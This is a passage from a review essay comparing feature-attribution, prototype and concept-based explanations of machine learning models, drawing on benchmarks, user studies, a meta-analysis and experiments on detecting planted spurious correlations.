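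*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proves this in its appendix by finding the input, out of all possible inputs, where g\* is most wrong, and taking the straight line from x₀ to that input as the new neighbourhood. The largest error on this line is the largest error g\* makes anywhere. It can't be smaller than d(f, G), because even the best simple model has a largest error of d(f, G).

A model with one input shows how two explanations can both be right. Let

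$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$$

which is a steady slope with small, fast ripples on it. The gradient is 1 + 5cos(50x), so at x = 0 it is 6. If we instead fit a straight line to the function over the whole interval from −1 to 1, by least squares, its slope is 0.994. The two lines make very different predictions:

| | True output | Line with slope 6 | Line with slope 0.994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
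| x = 1 | 0.974 | 6.000 | 0.994 |

The gradient is accurate only for tiny changes in x, and the fitted line only for large ones. SmoothGrad can produce either answer, depending on how much noise is used. It gives a slope at zero of 5.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01, 1.2 with 0.05, and 1.0 with 0.1. So people can use SmoothGrad on the same model and disagree about how much x matters only because they chose different amounts of noise.

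The same example shows how weak the theorem can be. It guarantees only that any straight line will differ from this function by at least 0.1 somewhere on the interval. The fitted line's error rarely exceeds 0.1, so someone who can tolerate an error of about that size can use the line everywhere and doesn't need a second explanation.

For someone who cares about slopes, however, any single value given for the slope is wrong by at least 5 somewhere, because the function's slope ranges from −4 to 6. If f is itself a weighted sum, d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

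The theorem guarantees that an explanation will do badly in some neighbourhood, but not that another will do better there or that anyone will care about that neighbourhood. Han and colleagues compared methods experimentally on data about life expectancy and home loans. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the model's output changed. A smaller change meant a better explanation.

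In tests that set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. In tests that added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. This is direct evidence that no single method is best on every test, but all of these methods are feature-based, so it doesn't compare feature-based explanations with the other kinds. The results also mean that researchers can decide which method does best by choosing the test.

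Han and colleagues suggest choosing methods that recover the model's own weights when the model is a weighted sum. For example, if the model is f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the input is (2, 5), the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, 3 and 2. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by its input, 6 and 10, which reverses the ranking. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous data, along with modified versions of some of the others. For yes-or-no data they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion.

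This principle is useful, but it favours people who want to know the effect of adding one unit to a feature. For someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed to the total, 6 and 10 are the correct numbers.

The theorem can't show that no family is best, because it covers only local approximations. The proof would work for a short list of rules or a small decision tree fitted around one input, but the framework leaves out Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and several other kinds of heatmap. It also leaves out a gallery of typical cardinals and a TCAV score, because neither is a simplified copy of the classifier near one photo.

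### Trade-offs between desirable properties

Pluralists can also argue that no explanation has every desirable property, so tasks that need different properties need different explanations. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* describes a trade-off between faithfulness to one model and stability across models. This trade-off matters in practice, because importance rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed, and bringing reversals below 1% required averaging over at least 25 models.

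A lender explaining a refusal needs the scores from the model that made it, while an economist studying what predicts default would prefer the average. However, this trade-off is also within feature attribution. Showing that no family is best requires either a trade-off that applies to all the families or evidence that different families are strong on different properties.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) made it possible to check this for heatmaps and prototypes. It introduced a dataset of 50,500 computer-drawn images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because the birds are artificial, researchers can redraw a picture without the beak and measure how much the model's score falls, which estimates how much the beak mattered. Half of the training images show birds with random parts removed, so that a missing beak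 wouldn't confuse the model merely by being unfamiliar.

To compare different kinds of explanation, Hesse and colleagues converted each one into scores for the five parts. For a heatmap, they added up the scores of the pixels in each part. For ProtoPNet, they multiplied each prototype's similarity by its weight and assigned the result to the area inside the prototype's box. They then measured three properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

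- Completeness is high if the explanation includes the parts that the model needs and leaves out the parts it ignores.
- Correctness is high if the parts' scores are in the same order as their measured effects. It equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation, so 0.5 means no relationship.
- Contrastivity is high if explanations for two other species highlight the parts that the bird shares with each of them. Guessing would score about 0.5.

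The results below cover some of the 24 combinations of method and network. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design. BagNet classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so its heatmap is part of its own computation. RISE hides random areas of a photo and measures the effect on the output.

| Method | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
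|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients | ViT | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients, ignoring signs | ViT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| RISE | ViT | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Heatmap methods have clear trade-offs. On the vision transformer, RISE was better than integrated gradients at ranking the parts, but worse on the other two properties. Ignoring the signs of integrated gradients made them more complete but much less contrastive, probably because negative scores help show which parts don't belong to a species.

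Comparisons between families give pluralism less support. Integrated gradients and BagNet both beat ProtoPNet on all three properties. ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so the parts that its explanations ranked highest tended to matter least. If these were the only tasks that mattered, and ProtoPNet were the best possible prototype-based method, feature attribution would dominate prototypes.

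Hesse and colleagues warn against reading the scores that way, because comparing different types of explanation is not completely fair. Heatmaps are designed to give each part a score, while prototypes are supposed to show a resemblance. The conversion also put LIME at a disadvantage. LIME's weights could have ranked the patches, but the researchers treated its output as a yes or no for each pixel, so it got zero for correctness and contrastivity.

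But ProtoPNet also did poorly when Hesse and colleagues tested its resemblances directly. Of 1,000 patches it had matched to prototypes, only 510 touched the same part of the bird as the prototype did. About a quarter (26.3%) touched no part, and 18.5% contained four or five of the five parts. Unfair conversion can't explain these results, which are strong evidence against ProtoPNet on this dataset. But the benchmark included no newer prototype network and no concept-based method, so it can't rank the three families.

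Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that explanation methods rest on different assumptions about what an explanation is and how anyone could know it, so comparisons between them may be difficult or even meaningless. If they are meaningless, the claim that one family of methods dominates another would be neither true nor false.

The objection goes too far for practical purposes. A developer who wants to know whether the model needs the beak can remove it from the image and check whether the prediction changes, regardless of the philosophical assumptions behind the heatmap. Those assumptions also don't correspond to the families of explanation. Mattioli and colleagues place the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients in three different schools of thought, although all three are feature attributions.

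### Does pluralism protect weak methods?

A critic can object that pluralism makes every method defensible, because whenever a method fails a test, its supporters can reply that it answers a different question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts a similar complaint about van Fraassen. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that he put no limits on what counts as a relevant reason. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use the positions of the planets to explain the time of a person's death. Van Fraassen can reply that accepted science rules out astral influence. But that reply helps little when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something, as researchers in explainable AI do.

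Judging explanations only by whether they satisfy people is also risky. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) imagines a small boy who asks a medical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome. The correct answer is no use to him because he can't understand it, which supports fitting explanations to their audience. But the paper also suggests that if the only aim is to make cancer doctors trust an AI's diagnoses, hypnotising them would be enough.

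Pluralists can avoid both problems by separating which question to ask from whether an answer is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even traditional theories let people's interests decide what needs explaining. The claim that their interests also decide whether an answer explains it is much more radical. A birdwatcher can ask about tanagers instead of jays, but that choice doesn't change whether the crest affected the model's output.

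A method can therefore be useless for a task even if no family dominates. It is useless if people would do the task as well with no explanation, regardless of how other methods perform. ProtoPNet fails this test on FunnyBirds, with a contrastivity of 0.46, and SHAP largely failed it in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on small changes.

Some methods may fail more generally. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), explanations from common post hoc methods add nothing to what a user already knows about a model, unless the user can assume that the model is fairly simple or robust. In the example with ripples, we can't infer anything about the model at x = 1 from its slope of 6 at x = 0 unless we know something about how quickly the slope can change.

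Bordt and colleagues similarly criticise methods that have no clear question. They compare explanations to statistics such as a mean or a p-value, which summarise something complicated in a few numbers and are useful only if people know what those numbers mean. A counterfactual meets this standard because it plainly answers the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" In their view, feature attributions mostly don't, since the methods are all supposed to show which features are important but give conflicting results. This criticism is too harsh on methods whose question researchers have since worked out, such as the eight in Han and colleagues' table, but fair to any method that produces a picture without a stated question.

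*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) shows that pluralism is compatible with strict standards. It accepts that rival explanations can be valuable for different purposes, but holds that none should be trusted unless it is robust. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make the more basic request that researchers state a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. They use heatmaps as a cautionary example, because an attractive picture can make people feel they understand a model whether or not it is accurate. A claim that the crest is the main reason for "cardinal" meets their standard if it comes with a prediction, for example that removing the crest will lower the score for "cardinal" more than removing any other part.

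## Which kind helps people make better decisions

People who use an app to identify wild mushrooms can make two kinds of mistake. They can believe the app when it identifies a death cap as an edible parasol mushroom, or disbelieve it when it correctly identifies a parasol. An explanation improves their decisions if they make fewer of these mistakes with it than with the app's answer alone.

Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, compared feature-based, example-based and concept-based explanations on this task. They divided 501 people into four groups and asked them whether they thought the mushroom in each photo was edible and whether they would pick it, with help from a fictional app called Forestly. One group saw only the app's predictions. Another also saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, and a third saw similar mushrooms from the training photos. The last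 group saw concepts from network dissection (NetDissect), along with maps of where in the photo the neurons matched to those concepts were active.

Nearest-neighbour explanations improved decisions most overall, but the effects varied between mushrooms. The study is close to a direct test of the three families, although it included only one method from each, and nearest neighbours are not prototypes.

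The result fits what people had told the researchers earlier. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's own account of the project, describes two previous experiments in which the app showed heatmaps and neighbours together. One had 410 online participants, and the other used data from 328 visitors to an art festival in Linz, who scanned model mushrooms in an artificial forest. In both, people who saw the explanations made significantly more correct decisions than people without them. But most of the festival visitors who discussed the explanations with the researchers said they had mainly looked at the neighbours, and many seemed to find the heatmaps hard to use.

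In the third experiment, the researchers sorted the explanations into reassuring ones and worrying ones, such as a heatmap that highlights the grass behind the mushroom. They expected worrying explanations to help when the app was wrong and reassuring ones to help when it was right. The neighbours and named neurons seemed to work especially well in those cases. A reassuring explanation can do harm when the app is wrong.

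The average score for each kind of explanation depends partly on which mushrooms the researchers chose. They used only species with known lookalikes and made sure the app misidentified some of them. The ranking might be different for a more accurate app or for mushrooms that are easier to identify.

### Heatmaps against similar photos

An earlier experiment also found that neighbours were more useful than heatmaps, but only for some pictures. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 members of the public to judge whether an image classifier's labels were correct. Half judged photos from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes from animals to household objects, and half judged photos of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photo, the label, the classifier's confidence, a short definition of the label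 and three random training photos of that class.

For each dataset, one group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw either a heatmap or the three training photos of the predicted class most similar to the photo in question. Some heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and some from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small areas of the photo that best support the label. Others came from a program that highlights the most prominent object in a photo without using the classifier.

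| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM. On dogs, people shown neighbours or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than people shown no explanation. Grad-CAM made little difference on either dataset. It was about as useful as the heatmap that ignored the classifier, so any information it gave about the classifier's reasons didn't help people judge the classifier's labels.

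Nguyen and colleagues' examples suggest why the neighbours had opposite effects. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photo lacked. A heatmap would often just highlight the bird, whether the label was right or wrong. But when the classifier confused two similar dog breeds, such as a mountain dog and a Gordon setter, the neighbours looked right to anyone who didn't know dogs well.

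The results also depended on how often the classifier was wrong. A third of the photos in the pool were adversarial (altered with faint noise to make the classifier fail), and the classifier had mislabelled another third without any added noise. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial photos and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full dataset, neighbours were the best explanation for dogs as well. People who used them were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for a rule that accepted the classifier's label whenever its confidence was high enough. People who saw only the confidence score, or the score and a heatmap, did worse than this rule.

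So neighbours could be among the best or the worst explanations of dog classifications, depending on the mix of photos. The experiment may also understate the value of examples in general, because even the control group saw three training photos of the predicted class.

Showing neighbours from only the predicted class makes it hard to notice a better alternative. *PCNN* (2023) describes a method that instead shows one neighbour from each of several likely classes. For example, a user who sees a Gordon setter next to a mountain dog knows which two breeds to compare. In the paper's experiment, volunteers each judged 30 bird photos, drawn from a pool in which the model was wrong half the time. The paper reports that neighbours from several classes improve people's accuracy.

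### Heatmaps against prototypes

Results for nearest neighbours can't tell us how well prototype networks would do. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two such networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two kinds of heatmap. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether a certain part is present in the photo. Each of the study's 19 experiments had 50 participants.

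In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same photo, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was right. The researchers hid the names of the species so knowing about birds would not help. The table gives the results for birds. Its last column covers only photos the model classified correctly.

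| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right answer chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Explanations don't help people rely on an AI appropriately if they make people trust it whether or not it is right.

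The best method also differed between the two tasks. Grad-CAM did best when people chose from four answers, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. But when people judged one prediction at a time, those shown Grad-CAM explanations believed correct predictions only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 20 points for ProtoPNet and 18 for BagNet. Individual scores varied widely, so small differences in the table mean little.

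Grad-CAM's 71.2% is weaker evidence than it looks. When the model was wrong, people with Grad-CAM found the right answer only 26.4% of the time, but when asked which answer the model had predicted, they were right 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps seem to have helped them recognise the model's prediction, whether or not it was right. A real user doesn't need this help, because the app shows them the prediction. Grad-CAM's lead over BagNet was also only half as large on ImageNet, where they scored 51.2% and 38.4%.

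Kim and colleagues had to simplify the prototype explanations to make them manageable. Participants didn't see ProtoPNet's scores and weights, and followed only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's tree. Each method also explained a different network. The experiments had no control group without explanations, because people with neither explanations nor species names would have had no basis for answering. *HIVE* therefore shows that people struggle with all four methods, but not whether any of them is better than an AI's answer alone.

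### Concepts against a grid of pictures

Concept-based explanations have had fewer tests of this kind. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people learn more about a model from these explanations than from looking at a set of pictures and the model's answers. Their 240 participants had to work out which properties of a picture affected the model's output, which is closer to looking for faults than to making decisions with the model's advice.

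The pictures showed two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. When the legs were between these two positions, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so colour could help the model tell them apart. Block shape was also correlated with the animal. Because the pictures were artificial, the researchers could change one property at a time and measure the effect. Moving the legs reversed 41.7% of the model's predictions, changing the colour reversed 7.1%, and changing the shape reversed 3.9%.

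One group saw a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, ordered from those the model classified as Peekies with high confidence to those it classified as Stretchies with high confidence. A second group saw concepts that a program had extracted from the network. A third saw counterfactuals, in which a picture changed gradually until the model's classification changed. People with the grid identified the relevant properties better than people with the concepts. People with counterfactuals did about as well as those with the grid overall, and better on some properties. The grid left room for improvement, since people in a preliminary study had struggled to find both biases with it.

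This is a poor result for automatically extracted concepts, but weaker evidence against named ones. Each concept was a row of five pictures with a region highlighted, and participants had to work out what the pictures had in common. Even the concepts most closely related to the model's output correlated with it at only 0.21 to 0.34. A bottleneck model with a score labelled "red" would have made the colour bias much easier to find.

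Sixt and colleagues also noticed in their pilot studies that people considered a model ready for use even when they knew it was biased, so an explanation can teach people something true about a model without changing what they decide.

### The average over many experiments

Individual experiments like these are small and contradict one another, so it is better to look at the average across many. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how often people made correct classifications, and compared people who had explanations with people who had only an AI's answer or no help.

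The studies used different tasks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. An improvement of 5 points is large if nearly everyone scores between 68% and 72%, and small if scores range from 20% to 100%. The standardised mean difference (SMD) allows for this by dividing the improvement by the spread of the scores:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{mean score with explanations} - \text{mean score without}}{s}$$

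where s is the standard deviation of individual scores within the groups. If people average 71% with explanations and 70% without, and s is 10 points, the SMD is 0.1.

People who had an AI's answer and an explanation did moderately better than people with no help, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.52. Their advantage over people who had only the AI's answer was much smaller, with an SMD of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of scores is 10 percentage points, that is less than one extra correct decision in a hundred. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one with only the AI's answer about 52.5% of the time.

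Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The SMD was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall SMD fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The type of explanation made no clear difference:

| Explanation | SMD compared with the AI's answer alone | 95% confidence interval |
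|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

These results don't show that feature attribution helps more than examples do. Only the interval for feature attribution excludes zero, but the interval for examples is wide enough to include both a slight harm and an effect twice as large as that of feature attribution. The test for differences between the three types gave p = 0.49, so differences at least this large would appear about half the time even if all three worked equally well.

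This is good evidence that the usual kinds of explanation don't add much on average, and that a developer can't expect a large improvement just from switching between features and examples. But Haag didn't include concept-based explanations, and the results may not apply to prototype networks, because "example-based" is a broad category and most of the studies used post hoc methods. Haag also excluded studies in which people predicted a model's output, and studies in which people saw the explanation after deciding, to help them learn for next time.

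### Puzzles, logic questions and written explanations

Haag suggests that cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, explains the weak results. According to this theory, people solve a problem by forming a mental picture of it from the task and the information they are given. They do well when the information has a form that suits the task. When it doesn't, they have to translate it first, which takes effort and causes mistakes. For instance, a timetable is good for finding the next train, but a map is better for planning a route.

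If this is right, the same kind of explanation should help with some tasks and hinder others, so the kind alone shouldn't predict much. But Haag used the theory to interpret the results afterwards, and did not classify the studies by how well each explanation suited its task. The theory could explain almost any pattern of results this way, so testing it requires comparing explanations across different tasks.

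Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using visual puzzles and logic questions. In the puzzles, people work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel. The logic questions came from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and involve finding what follows from a short argument. For both tasks, the researchers selected ten difficult items, of which the AI had got six right and four wrong.

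On the puzzles, 100 students worked in five equal groups. The group with no help got 24.6% right, and the four groups that saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. One of these four saw only the answer. The other three also saw either a heatmap, an explanation written by a language model, or the probability the AI gave each option. The group that saw probabilities scored highest, but none of the differences between the four groups was statistically significant.

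The type of help mattered a great deal on the logic questions. All 80 participants got the AI's answer, and 20 of them got no other help.

| Help with the logic questions | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
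| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People with explanations from a language model did significantly better than every other group. They were the only group to beat the AI, which was right 60% of the time. They accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, although they still left more than half of those uncorrected.

Cognitive fit may explain part of the result. The logic questions are made of words, so a written explanation can follow the argument step by step, whereas a reader has to turn a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. But fit can't be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations were also in words and helped much less. The two experiments also used different AI models, ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialised network for the puzzles, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that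 they can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model. With only 20 students in each group, the exact figures are uncertain too.

Written explanations now compete with all three families. In one sentence, a language model can point to part of a picture, compare it with a familiar case and name the property that matters. Nobody has to label concepts or learn to read a heatmap. However, the text may not accurately describe how the model reached its output, even when it gives excellent advice about the problem.

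An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the puzzle experiment, people with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people with probabilities, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 27 students first solved the puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally an explanation, either written or a heatmap. When they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% but their confidence hardly changed. After the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not (48.8%).

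### What an average near zero can hide

An average effect near zero could mean that the kind of explanation doesn't matter, or that it matters in opposite ways in different cases. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment has an example of each. Calculated from their means and standard deviations, and assuming groups of equal size, the SMD for nearest neighbours compared with confidence scores alone was about +0.5 on ImageNet and −0.4 on dogs, which average about 0.05. For Grad-CAM, the two figures were about 0.02 and −0.11, which average −0.05. Both averages are close to zero, but Grad-CAM did very little on either dataset, while nearest neighbours were quite helpful on ImageNet and quite harmful on dogs.

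Opposite effects can also cancel out within a single task. Let c be the share of cases where the AI is right, A the share of its correct answers that people accept, and R the share of its wrong answers that they replace with the right one. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = cA + (1 - c)R$$

In the puzzle experiment, c was 0.6. People with written explanations had A = 84.2% and R = 16.2%, so their accuracy was 57.0%. People with probabilities had A = 75.8% and R = 37.5%, so their accuracy was similar, at 60.5%, despite the different A and R. If the same people behaved the same way with a better AI, written explanations would give higher accuracy than probabilities once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would be 77.4% with written explanations and 72.0% with probabilities. The differences in A and R were not statistically significant,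 and people may well behave differently with a better AI, so these numbers only illustrate how the AI accuracy chosen for an experiment can determine which explanation does better.

Some evidence suggests that large benefits in many studies are not cancelling out large harms in many others. If they were, the results should vary much more than chance would predict. Haag measured this variation with I², the percentage of the variation between results that chance can't account for. For the comparison with AI advice alone, I² was 50%, but removing five unusual results out of 68 reduced it to 15%, while the average effect stayed at about 0.1. Most of the remaining results are therefore consistent with a small benefit of roughly the same size.

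Removing the most extreme results makes the rest look more alike, and small studies are too imprecise to reveal moderate differences. More importantly, I² measures variation between studies, each of which has already averaged over its items, so it doesn't show when an explanation helps people with one mushroom and misleads them about the next. The mushroom experiment and Nguyen and colleagues' examples suggest that much of the cancellation happens between individual items.

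The effects seem to depend less on the kind of explanation than on whether people can use it to check the answer, as Fok argued. Most people can see that a bee-eater doesn't have a lorikeet's colours, but many can't tell two similar breeds of dog apart. Readers can check a written argument against the logic question, but a heatmap over the right part of a bird doesn't help them name the species. This account doesn't fit every result, because people could also have checked the experts' explanations of the logic questions, and those did not raise accuracy nearly as much. But it does explain why nearest neighbours, which did best with mushrooms and on ImageNet, could make people worse at judging dogs.

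## Which kind reveals faults in a model

Unlike a mushroom picker checking whether one answer is right, a developer or auditor wants to know whether the model has learned the wrong thing. The model's accuracy may not reveal this. For example, if most X-rays of broken hips in both the training and test data came from one scanner, a model that recognises the scanner will do well on the test.

Explanations have exposed faults in models in several published cases. LIME, for instance, showed that an image network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Yet in experiments, people given explanations often struggle to find faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that in the published successes, somebody usually knew or suspected the fault before looking for it.

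### Planting a fault

To test whether this matters, the researchers trained image classifiers with deliberately planted faults. The classifiers sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified ten breeds of dog. In one version, the researchers pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto every pre-puberty hand X-ray in the training set. In other versions, they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background.

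To check that a model had learned the spurious signal, they took images that it did not assign to the affected class, added the signal and counted how many changed to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{predicts the class with the signal} \mid \text{did not predict it without})$$

If adding the tag changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 such X-rays, the score is 0.9. A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

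For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used a measure of how alike two pictures look. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty model's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- The unknown-signal measure compares the faulty and sound models' heatmaps for images without the tag. A high score is bad, because nothing in the heatmap would alert an engineer who had never seen the tag.
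- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for tagged images. A high score is bad, because the sound model would look faulty.

These are the results for the tag on X-rays of hands:

| Heatmap method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
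| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Heatmaps were fairly good at showing a tag that the engineer already knew about. Guided backpropagation scored best on this measure and worst on the other two. This fits the earlier finding that its heatmaps hardly change when researchers randomise a network's weights. A tag is a small block of sharp edges, so a method that traces edges will highlight the tag whether or not the model uses it.

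False alarms were a bigger problem with dogs. In a variant of the false-alarm measure, the researchers compared the fault-free model's heatmaps with the ideal heatmap for a faulty model. With the plain gradient, the similarity was 0.76, while the faulty model's own heatmaps scored 0.71 against the same ideal, so an engineer could easily have blamed the wrong model.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no warning of an unknown tag. However, three of the four methods scored low on this, meaning that the two models' heatmaps looked rather different. The conclusion is still reasonable in practice, because an engineer with only one model has no sound copy to compare it with. Heatmaps from two sound networks might also differ this much. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no heatmap method reliably revealed it, even in images that had it.

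TCAV, which measures how consistently a chosen concept pushes the output towards a class, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. It missed the blur but raised no false alarms about sound models. When the researchers tested only concepts that a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the faulty and sound models.

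The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the output for a test image. When the test image had any of the three spurious signals, including the blur, a faulty model's most influential training images were more likely to have that signal too. But the engineer has to choose a test image with the signal and then notice what the training images have in common. One standard check on these rankings measures the share of top images from the same class as the test image. This check could be falsely reassuring, since the tagged images all belong to one class.

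### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table shows the median answers.

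| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Their median rating was 2, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation. Without a warning, all three explanations made people significantly less willing to recommend the model, but not enough to stop a release, since no group clearly rejected it.

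The warning may account for part of TCAV's success. People with TCAV scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one with or without the warning, and the warning lowered their ratings of both models by a point. SmoothGrad also produced a one-point gap in both groups, while influential training images produced none. The table doesn't show that the warning made anyone better at telling the two models apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle the question.

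### Suspected and unsuspected faults

A developer who suspects a particular fault can often test for it without any explanation. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that their own models were faulty by adding the tag and counting how many predictions changed, and a hospital could do the same. Concept-based methods are most useful when a developer can't edit the suspected signal into an image but can collect examples of it, such as scans from an old machine. A heatmap can also help confirm a visible fault, as long as the image contains the signal and the developer asks about the class it affects. Because of the false alarms, the developer should then remove the signal and run the model again.

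TCAV is little help with an unsuspected fault, because nobody would think to supply the concept. Heatmaps and influential training images don't require a hypothesis, so they are better suited to open-ended exploration. The unknown-signal measure may underrate them, since it assumes that the engineer sees only images without the tag. If a hospital tags most of its X-rays of one group of patients, an ordinary sample of test images from that hospital will include tags, and a heatmap could highlight one.

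A gallery of prototypes could help in the same way, although Adebayo and colleagues tested neither prototype networks nor concept bottleneck models. But the experiments with coloured squares and JPEG compression suggest that a gallery reveals only faults that people can see in the pictures. Methods that extract concepts automatically, such as ACE, have a similar limit. Because ACE divides images into segments, Adebayo and colleagues expect it to find a tag but miss a blur.

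### Known concepts in language models

The difference between suspected and unsuspected faults now also matters in a dispute about sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activity into components that people or other models then name. Developers hope to use these components to notice when a model is relying on something it shouldn't.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect 500 known concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in text. The methods used the internal activations of two language models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Most could learn each concept from 144 labelled examples. To make detection harder, some test passages used a related word in a different sense. The score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

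| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder component chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
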